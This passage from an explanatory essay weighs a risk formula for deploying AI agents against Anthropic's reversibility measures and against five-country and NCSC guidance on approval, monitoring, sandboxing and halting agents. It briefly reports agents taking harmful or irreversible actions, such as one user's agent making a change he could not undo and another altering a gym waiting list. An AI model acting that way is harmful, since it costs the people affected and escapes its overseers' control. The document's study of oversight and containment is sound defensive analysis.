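In the formula, an expert user lowers p by refusing dangerous commands and raises d by recognising a bad result. That makes the rule useful, but it leaves out r. Andrew worked for a company that sells AI products and understood at once what his agent had done, yet he couldn't reverse it. And an office worker who can't read commands may be safe with a fairly loosely confined agent if the shared folder has good backups and the agent can't contact anyone.

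Expertise also gives less protection when somebody deceives the user, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise with Claude Code.

In practice, Anthropic pays more attention to reversibility than its rule suggests. Cowork has an option to prevent deletions, which are among the hardest changes to undo. The company also observes that operators can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to a live system. Both measures limit the irreversible changes an agent can make, whoever supervises it.

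### What the cyber agencies advise

The five-country guidance, which the US agency CISA (2026) helped write and announced on 1 May 2026, uses several of the same factors as the formula. Under it, organisations should classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which correspond to L, p and r. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should then decide which actions need human approval. Much of the advice on monitoring is about raising d.

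The guidance gives much less weight to qV, the value of the work. It limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and, until security practices and standards mature, puts resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In the first version of the glob comparison, the looser setting came out $37 ahead when people could undo most of the harm. An organisation following the guidance would not accept a tenfold increase in harm for that gain.

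The guidance's caution is easier to defend for its intended readers, who include governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A harmful action there could cost far more than $5,000, and the public would bear much of the cost. But the restriction to low-risk tasks doesn't fit all of the guidance's advice. It also recommends that both several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, which is apparently meant for organisations that will use agents for such actions anyway.

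Another argument for caution is that operators rarely know the numbers the formula needs. If a company completes 100 upgrades in the looser setting without harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.2%, it would need about 1,500 upgrades without harm. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends starting with little access and autonomy, expanding them as evidence accumulates, and withdrawing them after failures. This limits the losses while the operator learns, but a short trial provides little evidence about rare harm.

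The NCSC goes further in its own summary of the guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. Under the formula, such an agent could be deployed if its work were valuable enough and its mistakes did little harm. The NCSC's standard is safer, because an organisation that can't monitor an agent can't find out how often it causes harm or how serious that harm is.

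The NCSC published further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents involving agents. It tells organisations to always run agents in a robust sandbox, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. A selective setting can still meet this advice, since a sandbox can give an agent plenty of freedom in its own project while blocking the routes by which data could leak. The NCSC also wants operators to be able to halt an agent immediately and to make it easy for outsiders to see whose agent is contacting them. A gym that knew whose agent had changed its waiting list could complain to the right person in time for the lost place to be restored. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, this advice is interim, and the NCSC is still developing formal guidance to replace it.
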